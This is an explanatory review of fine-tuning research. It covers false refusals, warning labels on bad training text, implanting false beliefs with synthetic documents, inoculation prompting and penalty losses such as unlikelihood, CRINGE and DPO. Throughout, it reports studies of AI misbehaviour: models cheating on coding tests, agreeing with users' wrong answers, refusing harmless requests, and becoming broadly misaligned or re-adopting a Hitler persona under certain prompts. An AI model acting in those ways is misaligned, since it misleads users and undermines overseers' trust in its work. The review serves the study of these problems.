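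The model may have learned a new shortcut, though. In both pairs that the paper prints, the harmless request is a question and the harmful one is a command such as "Advocate" or "Write a compelling argument", so a model could tell them apart without understanding propaganda. One could test this with harmless commands, such as "Write a neutral summary of the refugee policy".

The improvement was also apparently limited to the topics used in training. In another version of the training, the harmless halves of the pairs cut false refusals on political questions from 53.0% to 4.6%, but the refusal rate on Röttger and colleagues' questions, which cover unrelated topics such as Python processes, stayed at 13.2%.

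More general harmless data did reduce refusals of those questions, but it also undid most of the safety gained by training on refusals. In two runs that also used the model's own answers to everyday requests, the model refused an average of 3.0% of the 250 safe questions and gave unsafe responses to 20.6% of broader harmful requests, compared with 2.0% and 26.3% for the original model. Training on refusals alone had cut unsafe responses to about 0.2%.

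The researchers also tried nearly 12,000 harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as prompts about morphine in academic chemistry. These reduced false refusals too, but the paper contradicts itself on whether they made harmful answers more or less common.

### Harmless counterexamples in a prompt

These results suggest that a developer writing a prompt for the bank's rule against share advice could include both a refusal of "Which shares should I buy?" and a helpful answer to "What is a share?" An example answer to "When does the branch open?" would probably help less, because that question doesn't resemble anything the rule forbids. Even with a good counterexample, the chatbot might still refuse to help a customer who wants to share an account.

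But a few examples in a prompt may not have the same effect as hundreds in training, because they don't change the model's weights. Cui and colleagues tested a defence that puts examples in the prompt to discourage harmful answers. Of the defences they tried on GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3-70b, it produced the most refusals of harmful requests but also the most false refusals.

Direct tests of harmless counterexamples in prompts are hard to find. *Mitigating Exaggerated Safety in Large Language Models* (Ray and Bhalani, 2024) comes closest. It tested three prompting strategies on four models that had refused 26.1% of safe requests, and reports that a combination of strategies reduced false refusals by 92.9%. Giving examples worked best for Llama 2, while other strategies worked better for Gemma, Command R+ and Phi-3. The drop in false refusals could mean that the models became more willing to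 answer everything, including harmful requests, and the paper describes its strategies as ways to "jailbreak" the models' decision-making.

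## Does a warning label stop a model learning the text it labels?

Training text often contains bad examples with warnings. A security tutorial may print unsafe code under the words "DO NOT USE", and a fact-checking site may repeat a rumour to deny it. A developer who fine-tunes a model on such text might expect it to learn what to avoid.

Ordinary fine-tuning makes no such distinction. It adjusts the model's weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

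loss = −[log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + log P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …]

The loss falls whenever the model gives a higher probability to the next token in the training text. If a document contains a warning followed by 200 tokens of unsafe code, fine-tuning on it raises the probability of all 200, just as it would without the warning.

Training raises the probability of the code when it follows the warning, so the model could in principle learn to write such code only after "DO NOT USE". The loss doesn't favour this, though, because the documents don't show what the model should write when there is no warning. The same weights produce the model's output with and without the warning, so changing one is likely to affect the other. Similarly, training on refusals makes a model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

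### Vulnerable code with a warning

In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested this on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. The training sets mixed clean code with code containing security flaws, prose about such flaws, or passing references to them (in fiction about hacking, for instance). Enkhbayar then asked each fine-tuned model for new code, such as database queries and login systems.

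| Training text | Outputs with vulnerable code | Outputs with warning text |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.7% | 0% |
| Vulnerable code presented as correct | 83.3% | 0% |
| Vulnerable code with warnings | 76.7% | 100% |
| Prose descriptions of vulnerabilities | 33.3% | 12% |
| Passing references | 23.3% | 0% |
| Extra secure code | 10.0% | 0% |

Enkhbayar concludes that the warnings gave essentially no protection, because the difference between 83.3% and 76.7% is not statistically significant. But the experiment was probably too small to show that the two rates are equal. The paper doesn't state a sample size, but all six rates for vulnerable code are multiples of 1/30, which suggests 30 outputs per condition. The 6.7-point difference would then have a margin of error of about 20 points, so the warnings might have cut the rate by as much as 27 points or raised it by as much as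 13.

The 60-point gap between the warning-trained model and the original is much too large to be chance, so training on code with warning labels taught the model to write that code. With 30 outputs, neither the rate for prose descriptions nor the rate for passing references is reliably higher than the original model's 16.7%.

Another interpretation is that the warning-trained model learned to write labelled examples of bad code, not to recommend bad code. The last column of the table shows that every output from this model included the warning, so it never produced vulnerable code without one. The model trained on the same kind of code without warnings did so 83.3% of the time. A user who reads the warning-trained model's output will at least see the warning, but the code is still no use to someone who wanted a working login page, and it could be dangerous if another program runs it automatically.

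Nearly a quarter of the outputs didn't contain vulnerable code, and the model put the warning on those too. It may have learned to start almost any answer that way. A researcher could test how much the vulnerable code depends on the warning by starting the model's answer with an ordinary line of code instead of the warning.

Enkhbayar argues that models represent describing a vulnerability the same way they represent creating one. The evidence comes from a different model, Gemma-2-2B. An internal feature associated with running code was about as active when the model wrote vulnerable code with a warning as without one, and much less active when it wrote secure code. But the model was writing vulnerable code with or without the warning, so a feature that tracks the code should be active in both cases. The result doesn't rule out other features that distinguish a warning from a recommendation.

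### Whether a prompt can undo it

Enkhbayar also claims that prompting can't correct what the model has learned, but one of the paper's own results conflicts with this. Of the 15 system prompts tested, those that asked for secure code, told the model to act as a security expert or had it reason about security first made no difference. But when the prompt warned the model that its training might be compromised, the rate of vulnerable code fell to 0%. Enkhbayar considers this impractical because a developer would have to know about the problem, and because such a prompt may cause over-refusal. These are reasons not to rely on the prompt, but it still worked in the test.

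The 0% may be less impressive than it sounds. Another prompt, which said that security didn't matter, raised the rate of vulnerable outputs from 7% to 20%, so that test evidently started from 7%, not 76.7%. If the prompt that reached 0% also started from 7%, it may have prevented only about two vulnerable outputs in 30.

Prompts that encourage security apparently do little even for models that haven't been trained on examples with warning labels. *CIPHER* (2026), a benchmark for insecure code, found that seven models produced vulnerable code in 74.2% of outputs with neutral prompts and 71.7% with prompts that encouraged security. The failure of the ordinary security prompts therefore doesn't show that the habit learned from warning-labeled examples is unusually hard to change.

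### Fiction notices on false claims

There is more evidence on factual claims than on code. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on tens of thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated a false claim as true. They counted the model as believing the claim if its later answers were consistent with it.

They then put a notice at the top of every document, saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. This weakened the models' belief in claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It had little or no effect on more plausible claims, such as the idea that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Longer notices that identified the false parts of the document didn't help with the plausible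 claims either.

Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, found much the same with Qwen3-8B, a smaller model. In one set of documents, the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Strongly worded notices before and after each document said that none of it had happened. After training on four sets of documents with such notices, the models treated the planted claims as false in about 9% of answers. Without notices, the average was 15%. There is no sign that the notices helped, but one of the results without notices was very imprecise, so the difference is no reason to think that notices backfire.

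Penman calls this effect Negation Neglect, a term from earlier work by Mayne and colleagues. According to Penman, they also found that a model trained on examples of misbehaviour labelled as forbidden adopted the behaviour nearly as often as one trained on the same examples without labels. That experiment is closer to the case of forbidden examples than one using a false claim about the Olympics.

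However, a model that gives a false answer may still retain the true one. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The model then gave wrong answers when writing freely, but still assigned higher probability to the true answers in multiple-choice questions.

They also trained models on single false facts about current events. Among the models that stated the falsehood, those that retained the strongest internal preference for the truth gave the most misaligned answers to unrelated questions. On one set of questions, the correlation was 0.96 across 12 facts. If a warning led a model to represent a claim as false but still state it, the result could be worse than if the model represented the claim as true. This is speculative, because the training text in that study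 contained no warnings.

### Reading the same notice in a prompt

When Slocum and colleagues asked models whether the training documents were trustworthy, the models easily detected the disclaimer and identified the documents as false. Yet the disclaimer had little effect on what the models learned about the plausible claims.

One likely reason is that a notice in a prompt is still in the context when the model answers, while a notice in the fine-tuning data is not. When someone later asks who won the 100 metres, the model can use the warning only if it learned the warning along with the claim and the question leads it to recall both.

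Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, compared false facts in prompts with false facts learned in training. When the original Qwen3-8B went along with a false fact in its prompt, it nearly always cited the prompt as the source. On simple questions, it presented the fact as its own knowledge only 9% of the time. A refined version of the logit lens also showed words such as "false" and "wrong" more strongly in the model's internal activity than when the prompt contained no fact. This sign of disbelief largely disappeared in models fine-tuned on documents about the false fact. The facts had no warning labels, so the comparison concerns how well a model keeps track of a claim's source, not how well it follows a label.

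Labels in prompts don't always work well either. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions and measured how the answers of two models with about 2 billion parameters changed. They expressed each change in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of choosing the hinted option. The table converts the average changes into probabilities for an option the model would choose half the time without a hint.

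| Hint about option X | Shift in log-odds | Probability of choosing X |
|---|---|---|
| The user's dog thinks the answer is X | at least +2 | 50% → at least 88% |
| A malicious actor trying to mislead the model thinks it is X | about +0.44 | 50% → 61% |
| A professor thinks it is not X (Qwen) | −3.1 | 50% → 4% |
| A professor thinks it is not X (Gemma) | −1.5 | 50% → 18% |

Rejecting the option outright made it much less likely, even though the hint named it. But when Guo and colleagues put a hint in a quoted passage and added a warning not to trust it, the hint still made the option more likely, though by less than it did without the warning.

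A training notice with only the words "this document is synthetic" is like the doubtful source, and one with the words "Sheeran did not win" is like the outright rejection. But the fine-tuned models absorbed the claims even though Penman's notices stated plainly that the events had not happened, so weak wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The comparison is incomplete for code because Enkhbayar didn't test the warned-against code in a prompt. *SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI coding tools, put 200 vulnerable functions or their corrected versions into prompts. Models reproduced vulnerabilities no less often when shown the corrected code, but neither version carried a warning.

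### Labels that did change learning

A label can affect what a model learns if earlier training has made the label useful. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, demonstrated this with two random strings as labels. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages:

1. The model trained on definitions such as "xyz means Cleopatra", along with separate questions and answers about xyz. Definitions with one label always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other never did.
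2. The model trained on new definitions with the same two labels, but without any questions about them.

When the researchers asked about the new names, the model relied more on definitions with the reliable label. The difference was small but consistent, and it was greater in larger models. In the first stage, the label had helped the model predict other training text. A warning above vulnerable code may not help in this way if the rest of the training set never depends on it.

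The result has an unexplained exception. On a more direct test of what the names meant, the model did better with definitions that carried a label it had never seen than with those that carried the reliable label. It also learned some of the definitions it had reason to distrust.

Slocum and colleagues found that the surrounding text also made a difference when they fine-tuned a model on chats instead of documents. The system prompt in these chats listed the false facts, said they were false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the system prompt, the model no longer gave answers that fitted the false facts. A notice in the chats without the instruction to pretend did not stop the model from learning the plausible claims, so the instruction seems to have mattered more than the information that the claims were false. Inoculation prompting relies on a similar idea.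 The instruction was less effective in documents than in chats.

### Editing the gradient

Penman's alternative is to leave the notice out of the text and change how the model learns from it. At each training step, fine-tuning calculates a gradient, which indicates how to change each weight so that the text becomes more likely. Penman's method, Goggles, uses small networks to add a correction:

ordinary fine-tuning: update based on *g*

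fine-tuning with Goggles: update based on *g* + *r*

Here *g* is the gradient and *r* is the correction. The networks calculate *r* from the gradient, the model's internal activity on the text, and what the model has already learned during fine-tuning. Developers don't need the networks once training ends.

Penman trained the Goggles like this:

1. Language models wrote about 40,000 documents on roughly 4,000 subjects, some of them invented and others real but with false claims attached. Penman added four existing collections similar to the Sheeran documents.
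2. Qwen3-8B read a document together with a notice that it was fictional, and answered questions about it. These answers became the targets.
3. A fresh copy of the model trained on the documents without the notice, while the Goggles corrected its gradient.
4. Penman compared this copy's answers with the targets and adjusted the Goggles to bring them closer. A second comparison, on unrelated questions, penalised any change from the original model's answers.

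The method uses the model's ability to understand a notice in its prompt, and trains the Goggles to produce the same understanding through fine-tuning. Once trained, the Goggles can correct fine-tuning on new documents without a notice or target answers.

Penman tested two versions, one that taught the model to treat documents as fiction and one that taught it that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had planted them as a test. The table shows how often models treated the planted claims as false. The Sheeran and dentist columns (the dentist is an invented one in Portland) each come from long training on about 10,000 documents. The other two columns are averages over many short runs, one for invented novelists and one for a mixture of other invented subjects.

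| Training method | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without notices | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents with notices | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Goggles, fiction | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| Goggles, planted test | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| In-context distillation | 95% | 100% | not tested | not tested |

Penman reports an overall rate of about 91% with Goggles, compared with 9% for documents with notices. The 91% appears to combine both versions, but the fiction version alone still averages 88%, a very large improvement.

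In-context distillation trains the model on the documents while also training it on the answers of a copy that has read the notice. It did about as well as Goggles on the two sets where Penman tried it, so this result doesn't require editing the gradient. But distillation needs new questions and target answers for each subject. A set of Goggles can be reused across subjects, though only with one model, one kind of notice and one fine-tuning configuration, and training one set took about 190 hours of computing time on high-end graphics processors.

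Goggles could cause over-avoidance by making the model doubt true facts too. Penman checked this by asking about real facts related to the invented subjects. The fiction version changed the answers hardly more than ordinary fine-tuning did, and the planted-test version changed them slightly more. The planted-test models never mentioned Redwood when answering neutral questions, whereas Enkhbayar's model added its warning to everything.

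All of these tests used one 8-billion-parameter model and trained only a small add-on to its weights. Penman warns that the effect can disappear if fine-tuning uses a lower learning rate (smaller steps) than the Goggles' own training did. The long runs used smaller steps and still worked, perhaps because they took many more steps. Fine-tuning through Goggles also changed the add-on far more than usual in one direction, although limiting this change did little harm to the results.

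Penman hopes the method will let developers train models on examples of bad behaviour without teaching them to behave that way. The experiments covered only factual claims, so it is unknown whether the method would stop a model from writing vulnerable code. It also requires someone to identify the bad documents first. A developer who can do that could delete them instead, unless the model needs to learn to recognise what they contain.

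## Training that ties bad outputs to an instruction

Labelling bad examples can limit what a model learns from them if the label helps predict the rest of the training text. Suppose a developer puts one tag before every good document and another before every bad one. The tags help the model predict what follows, so training favours weights that produce good text after the good tag and bad text after the bad one. After training, the developer supplies only the good tag.

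In 2023, Korbak and colleagues used tags to mark text as good or bad during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large collection of text. This method requires someone to sort the good text from the bad. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites the tags as an example of tokens that acquire a meaning through training.

Inoculation prompting replaces the tags with an ordinary instruction. The developer trains a model on bad outputs paired with an instruction to produce them, then uses the model without that instruction. Suppose a firm fine-tunes its writing assistant on old product updates that are clear and accurate but full of "at the end of the day". During training, the firm adds the sentence "Use the phrase 'at the end of the day' often" to each request. After training, it leaves the sentence out. If the method works, the assistant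 learns the clear style but not the habit of using the phrase.

### The first experiments

Two groups developed the idea separately and published it in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths solutions written in Spanish and in capital letters. With no added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example carried the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish without capitals.

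The separation was imperfect. The instruction about Spanish also weakened GPT-4.1's habit of using capitals, though this did not happen in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

In a different paper with the same short title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested four tasks in which the training data taught both something useful and something unwanted.

| Model | Training data | Instruction during training | Result without the instruction |
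|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-7B | Code that passes only the test shown | Write code that works only on this test | Less cheating, more correct solutions |
| Llama 3 8B | Restaurant reviews where any mention of ambiance goes with a high score | Reviews about ambiance score higher | Recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Gemma 2B | Maths answers that praise and agree with a user who is always right | The user's solution is correct | Less agreement with wrong solutions, slightly lower accuracy |
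| Qwen-2-7B | Persuasive but abusive replies from Reddit | Write a mean reply | Less abuse with four of five instructions |

They also tried leaving the training prompts unchanged and asking for good behaviour only after training, which generally worked less well than inoculation. In the coding task, two of the four inoculation instructions left the model better at writing correct solutions than it had been before training, even though every training example showed cheating.

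### The instruction has to describe the behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad outputs, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced it by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts. Telling the model that its code often contains subtle errors also worked, but a placebo of similar length and style, which told it only that it writes code for users, did not.

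The model trained under the "malicious" instruction still wrote insecure code when asked for code. Tan and colleagues suggest this happened because the instruction described malice and not the coding flaws. A developer who wants to remove the insecure code itself would presumably have to ask for insecure code in training.

Wichers and colleagues found a similar pattern with flattery. Training with instructions to praise the user made the model praise users less, but it agreed with their wrong answers as much as before. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

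The description can rely on something the model learned earlier. Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B to associate "You are Bob" with Spanish answers and "You are Alice" with answers in capital letters, then used those sentences as inoculation instructions. "You are Bob" worked about as well as asking for Spanish directly, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than asking for capital letters.

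### Why a request can work better than a warning

If a model already writes Spanish when told to, Spanish training examples that follow such an instruction hold few surprises. The loss is low from the start, so training changes the weights less. Wichers and colleagues express the idea roughly like this:

rate after training = original rate + *k* × (rate in the training data − original rate under the instruction)

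The first two rates are for prompts without the instruction. The factor *k* measures how much of what the model learns under the instruction carries over to prompts without it.

In an invented example, a model writes insecure code 15% of the time, and all the training examples are insecure. With *k* at 0.8 for both instructions, the formula gives these results:

| Instruction during training | Original rate under it | Left to learn | Predicted rate afterwards, without it |
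|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 85 points | 100% |
| "Write insecure code" | 90% | 10 points | 23% |
| "Do not write insecure code" | 5% | 95 points | 91% |

The warning does so badly because it makes insecure code less likely before training, so each insecure example is more surprising and changes the model more.

Some evidence supports this account. Instructions that drew more of the bad behaviour from the original model generally worked better in training, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four tests. But those tests included neutral and irrelevant instructions, so part of the correlation may only reflect relevant instructions working better than irrelevant ones. In a separate check on 32 combinations of traits and instructions, *k* was close to 1.

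Other results don't fit the formula. None of the instructions made the original Qwen-2-7B cheat on coding tests, yet they worked in training. Showing Mixtral an example of cheating in the prompt caused no cheating before training but inoculated the model well. A bad example can therefore inoculate a model as an instruction does, for reasons the formula doesn't explain.

The formula also predicts a side effect similar to over-avoidance. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both empathetic and playful, under an instruction asking for playful answers. The model learned neither trait. Playful answers tend to be empathetic as well, so the instruction had already drawn out both traits.

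Direct comparisons between a request and a warning are harder to find. Neither 2025 paper includes a training run that replaces the request with a prohibition. The closest evidence may be the experiment by Slocum and colleagues, in which telling a model to pretend that false claims were true protected it better than a notice that they were false.

The model in Enkhbayar's experiment also learned to write the warnings itself, and those warnings may have cued it to produce the vulnerable code. An inoculation instruction, by contrast, is part of the prompt, so the developer can leave it out.

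In a method called recontextualization, the model first writes answers under a prompt that discourages bad behaviour, then trains on those answers under a prompt that permits such behaviour. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe this as teaching the model to resist bad behaviour even when the instructions allow it.

### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

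The formula assumes that, after training, the model behaves like its training data when given the training instruction, so the bad behaviour returns, as expected, when someone repeats that instruction. Dubiński and colleagues found that it can also return under instructions that only resemble the original, including some that mean the opposite.

One of their training sets, used on GPT-4.1, mixed ordinary answers with answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Another contained wrong answers to trivia questions, and a third contained insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The table shows how the models behaved after training under an instruction. The persona result is how often the model gave its name as Hitler, and the other results are how often the models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions.

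| Training set | Prompt during testing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hitler persona | No system prompt | 1% or less in seven of ten runs |
| | Training instruction: "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" | Nearly 100% |
| | Similar: "When roleplaying, be funny!" | 0% to 90%, depending on the run |
| | Opposite: "Never adopt any unexpected characters" | "Substantial" |
| Wrong trivia (GPT-4.1's own answers) | Training instruction | 11.6% |
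| | Similar: asks for obvious answers | None |
| | Opposite: asks for right answers | None |
| Insecure code for teaching | No added text | Near zero |
| | Teaching context, with a note that the answer contains no intentional errors | 7.1% |

A developer who saw the persona appear might well respond with "Never adopt any unexpected characters", and that prohibition could bring it back. This doesn't always happen; in the trivia experiment, asking for right answers did not bring back the bad outputs. In the teaching experiment, the note about errors contradicted the training prompts, but the teaching context matched them, so either could have been the cue.

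Some of the variation may be unrelated to inoculation. In models trained on the same persona data without the instruction, the rate was 31% with no system prompt and 69% with "When roleplaying, be funny!", so that prompt evidently brings out the persona even without inoculation. The training instruction, however, cut the rate to zero in those models but raised it to nearly 100% in the inoculated ones.

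A second instruction for the same data asked for the sort of answer a well-known 20th-century person might give. After training with it, fewer prompts brought back the persona, and these were only that instruction and close paraphrases of it. Dubiński and colleagues treat the two instructions as examples of what can happen, not as a guide to which kind is safer.

Harmless-sounding prompts can have the same effect after training on insecure code. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" brought back harmful answers in a model trained under the "malicious" instruction. Dubiński and colleagues got similar results by describing the model as truth-seeking or honest. These descriptions did not produce harmful answers in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

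### The model's own answers and its reasoning

Most of these experiments trained a model on text it hadn't written. In reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, the model usually learns from its own output. Dubiński and colleagues approximated this by having models write the wrong trivia answers themselves. The table shows how often the models later gave harmful answers to other questions when given the training instruction.

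| Model | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |

A finer test sorted the training answers by how likely the model was to have written them. Under the training instruction, DeepSeek gave harmful answers 0.2% of the time after training on the most likely answers and 7% to 9% of the time after training on the least likely. This fits the idea that surprising examples change a model more, but it doesn't explain why Qwen benefited so little from its own answers in the first test.

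Including reasoning in the training data may also help. DeepSeek's rate fell from 18.4% in the original run to 3.1% when it trained on Qwen's wrong answers and the reasoning behind them. The reasoning might be, for example, that the user wants an incorrect answer, which gives the model a harmless explanation for the error.

Most of that fall occurred even without the reasoning text. When the researchers had Qwen reason before answering but deleted the reasoning from the training data, DeepSeek's rate fell to 6.3%. The fairer comparison for the effect of including the reasoning is therefore 6.3% against 3.1%. Answer length may account for some of the drop from 18.4%, because answers in that run were at most eight words long, while the paper describes a minimum of 20 words for the other two.

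### Why a prohibition can act as a cue

The ban "Never adopt any unexpected characters" shares most of its content with the training instruction. Ramnauth and Scassellati found that a model represents a concept about as strongly whether the prompt bans it or requests it. If training ties the behaviour to that shared representation, the ban could bring it back. Inoculation usually includes no examples of good answers after a negated instruction, so training doesn't teach the model that "never" should change its behaviour.

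This would be a mention effect that training has created or strengthened, with a negation effect too weak to cancel it. Unlike priming in a model without this training, it occurs because training paired the words with the behaviour.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether internal representations predict which prompts revive a behaviour. They gave inoculated Qwen2.5 models a range of system prompts and recorded the internal state just before each answer. They measured how similar that state was to the average state in training, and how similar the prompt's text was to the training instruction. The table shows how well each measure ranked the prompts by how strongly they revived the behaviour.

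| Behaviour and model | Similarity of internal state | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Harmful answers, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

"Do not write in uppercase" reads much like the training instruction, "You always capitalize your responses", while a request to sound like a town crier does not. If the town crier request still brought back more capitals than the ban did, that would explain the negative correlations for capitals. So a prohibition seems to act as a cue only when it puts the model in a state like the one it was in during training, and a plain ban on capitals may not do that.

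The comparison somewhat favours the internal measure, because Kwon and colleagues used the layer where it worked best, although they apparently chose that layer with a separate set of prompts. The results are also only correlations, so to show that the internal state causes the behaviour to return, they would have to change the state directly and see whether the behaviour changed.

### Labels that users cannot type

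Anyone can type an English instruction, on purpose or by accident. Africa and Holmes replaced it with a new token:

1. They added a token to the model's vocabulary that ordinary typing cannot produce.
2. They trained only that token, using about 1,000 pairs of answers to the same request, one with the unwanted trait and one without. The model had to say, for instance, which of two answers had more of whatever the token stood for.
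3. They fine-tuned the model on bad examples with the token as the whole system prompt. Half of the training data showed good answers under other prompts, including negated versions of the instruction.
4. They removed the token before using the model.

The experiments used three models of around 30 billion parameters. One of them, Qwen3.6-27B, was trained on reckless advice about extreme sports that was labeled with an English instruction. When a user typed that instruction, the model gave harmful answers to 32% of unrelated questions. When the learned token was the label instead, typing the same English instruction produced harmful answers only 0.1% of the time.

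The results for other behaviours were mixed. The next table gives Qwen's rates when a user asks for the behaviour in English, except for abuse, which is scored from 0 to 100.

| Behaviour | Original model | English label in training | Learned token in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after training on cheating | 12.0 | 14.7 | 1.6 |
| Code that passes only the visible test | 31.5 | 75.6 | 29.7 |
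| Agreeing with wrong maths | 51 | 50.3 | 61.5 |
| Abusive replies | 59 | 25.4 | 50.0 |

On the first two, the token removed the extra risk that came with the English label. It failed on agreement with wrong maths, where it barely helped even when nobody asked for the behaviour (27.4%, against 29.8% with no inoculation). With the token, one model, OLMo, also learned less of the useful habit it was supposed to learn, which was adding historical background to its answers.

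Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the bad behaviour without deleting it. Someone with access to the weights could still bring some of it back in two of the three models.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) gave a new token its meaning before fine-tuning. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on synthetic documents about AI systems that misbehave in a "quarantine" context, marked by the token, and behave well everywhere else. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with a system prompt that placed it in the quarantine context.

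The model gave risky advice in 21% of cases when tested without the token, compared with 49% for a model that had not trained on the documents. The same system prompt did not help without the documents, which again suggests that a label needs a meaning before it can inoculate. But ordinary inoculation prompting worked better against risky advice, and the results did not hold reliably for smaller and larger models. O'Brien and colleagues call the boundary "leaky" because prompts similar to the quarantine prompt also brought back the behaviour without the token.

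### Ordinary use and the prompts that remain

Inoculation can greatly reduce bad outputs under ordinary prompts. Kwon and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models gave harmful answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt, compared with 48.1% under the training instruction. According to Dubiński and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning. Africa and Holmes note that Anthropic has used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6.

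When the cue appears, an inoculated model can behave better or worse than an uninoculated one. In the test that sorted the trivia answers by likelihood, DeepSeek gave harmful answers under the training instruction at most 8.7% of the time after inoculation, compared with 18% to 25% without inoculation. For the Hitler persona, inoculation raised the rate from zero to nearly 100%. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of six models more likely to misbehave when told to.

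If the unwanted output is "at the end of the day", tying it to an instruction hardly matters, since a user who asks for the phrase should get it. With insecure code, a cautious customer could write "You write secure code" in the system prompt and get harmful answers that the developer never saw in testing. Standard tests can miss this because they rarely repeat the wording of the training prompts. With inoculation, the developer at least wrote the training instruction, so they can test the finished model with paraphrases of it, prohibitions based on it, and the safety prompts that customers are likely to use.

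## Training that lowers the probability of bad outputs

Warning labels and inoculation prompting still train the model to write the bad text, and the developer relies on the surrounding words to limit the effect. A developer can instead reverse the training signal, so that each bad example makes the model less likely to write that text. The firm with the writing assistant could collect old drafts that use "at the end of the day" as filler and train against them, without labels or instructions.

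A model's probabilities always add up to 100%, so when a penalty lowers the probability of one output, the total probability of the others rises by the same amount. Which outputs gain depends on the rest of the loss and on which ones were already likely.

### Three losses

Unlikelihood training adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, designed it for models that repeat themselves. For an unwanted token c, the penalty is:

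unlikelihood loss = −log(1 − P(c))

This lowers the probability of the unwanted token and lets the probabilities of other tokens rise. The penalty is 2.3 when P(c) is 0.9 but 0.01 when P(c) is 0.01, so it is small once the token is unlikely.

Welleck and colleagues penalised every token that had appeared in the preceding text, except the correct next token. The exception matters because repetition is often correct. In human text, 49% of tokens had already appeared in the previous 128 words.

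Penalizing an unwanted token can make irrelevant tokens more likely. When the penalty and the ordinary loss have equal weight, training raises the probability of every other token if the unwanted one starts above 50%. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) points out this problem, and adds that when there are several unwanted tokens, the penalty may not lower the probability of all of them. If two of them have probabilities of 80% and 5%, pushing down the first can raise the second.

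CRINGE, a method that Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, developed for chatbots, chooses what should rise. It compares each token of a bad reply with an alternative drawn from the model's own top predictions:

CRINGE loss = log(1 + e^(score of bad token − score of alternative))

The loss lowers the bad token's score, which is the raw number that the model converts into a probability, and raises the alternative's score. If the sentence is "At the end of the day, customers want their parcels on time", the alternative first word might be "Ultimately". It might also be the start of another cliché, because the method relies on the model's top predictions being reasonable.

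Adolphs and colleagues tested both losses on a 400-million-parameter chatbot, alongside ordinary training on good replies. The last column shows how much the chatbot's wording overlaps with human replies in ordinary conversation, after training on the safety task.

| Training | Safe replies to toxic messages | Replies without contradictions | Overlap with human replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 59.4% | 79.3% | 15.9 |
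| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 92.3% | 16.5 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% | 16.5 |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% | 96.5% | 16.6 |

In the repeated version, a classifier labelled the chatbot's new replies, and training continued on the labelled replies. The 99.9% figure came from the same classifier, so it probably overstates the result, though a separate tool also rated the replies as much safer. The chatbot did no worse in ordinary conversation, but this test would not show whether it had started avoiding harmless messages that look toxic.

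Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, uses pairs of answers to the same request, one good and one bad:

DPO loss = −log σ(β × [change in log P(good) − change in log P(bad)])

Both changes are relative to the model before DPO. σ is the same function as in Rana's curve, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The loss lowers the probability of the bad answer relative to the good one, but doesn't prevent the probability of a third answer from rising.

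### When the good answer falls too

DPO rewards the gap between the two answers, so it can succeed while making both less likely.

| | Log-probability before | Log-probability after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | −10 | −12 | −2 |
| Bad answer | −10 | −20 | −10 |
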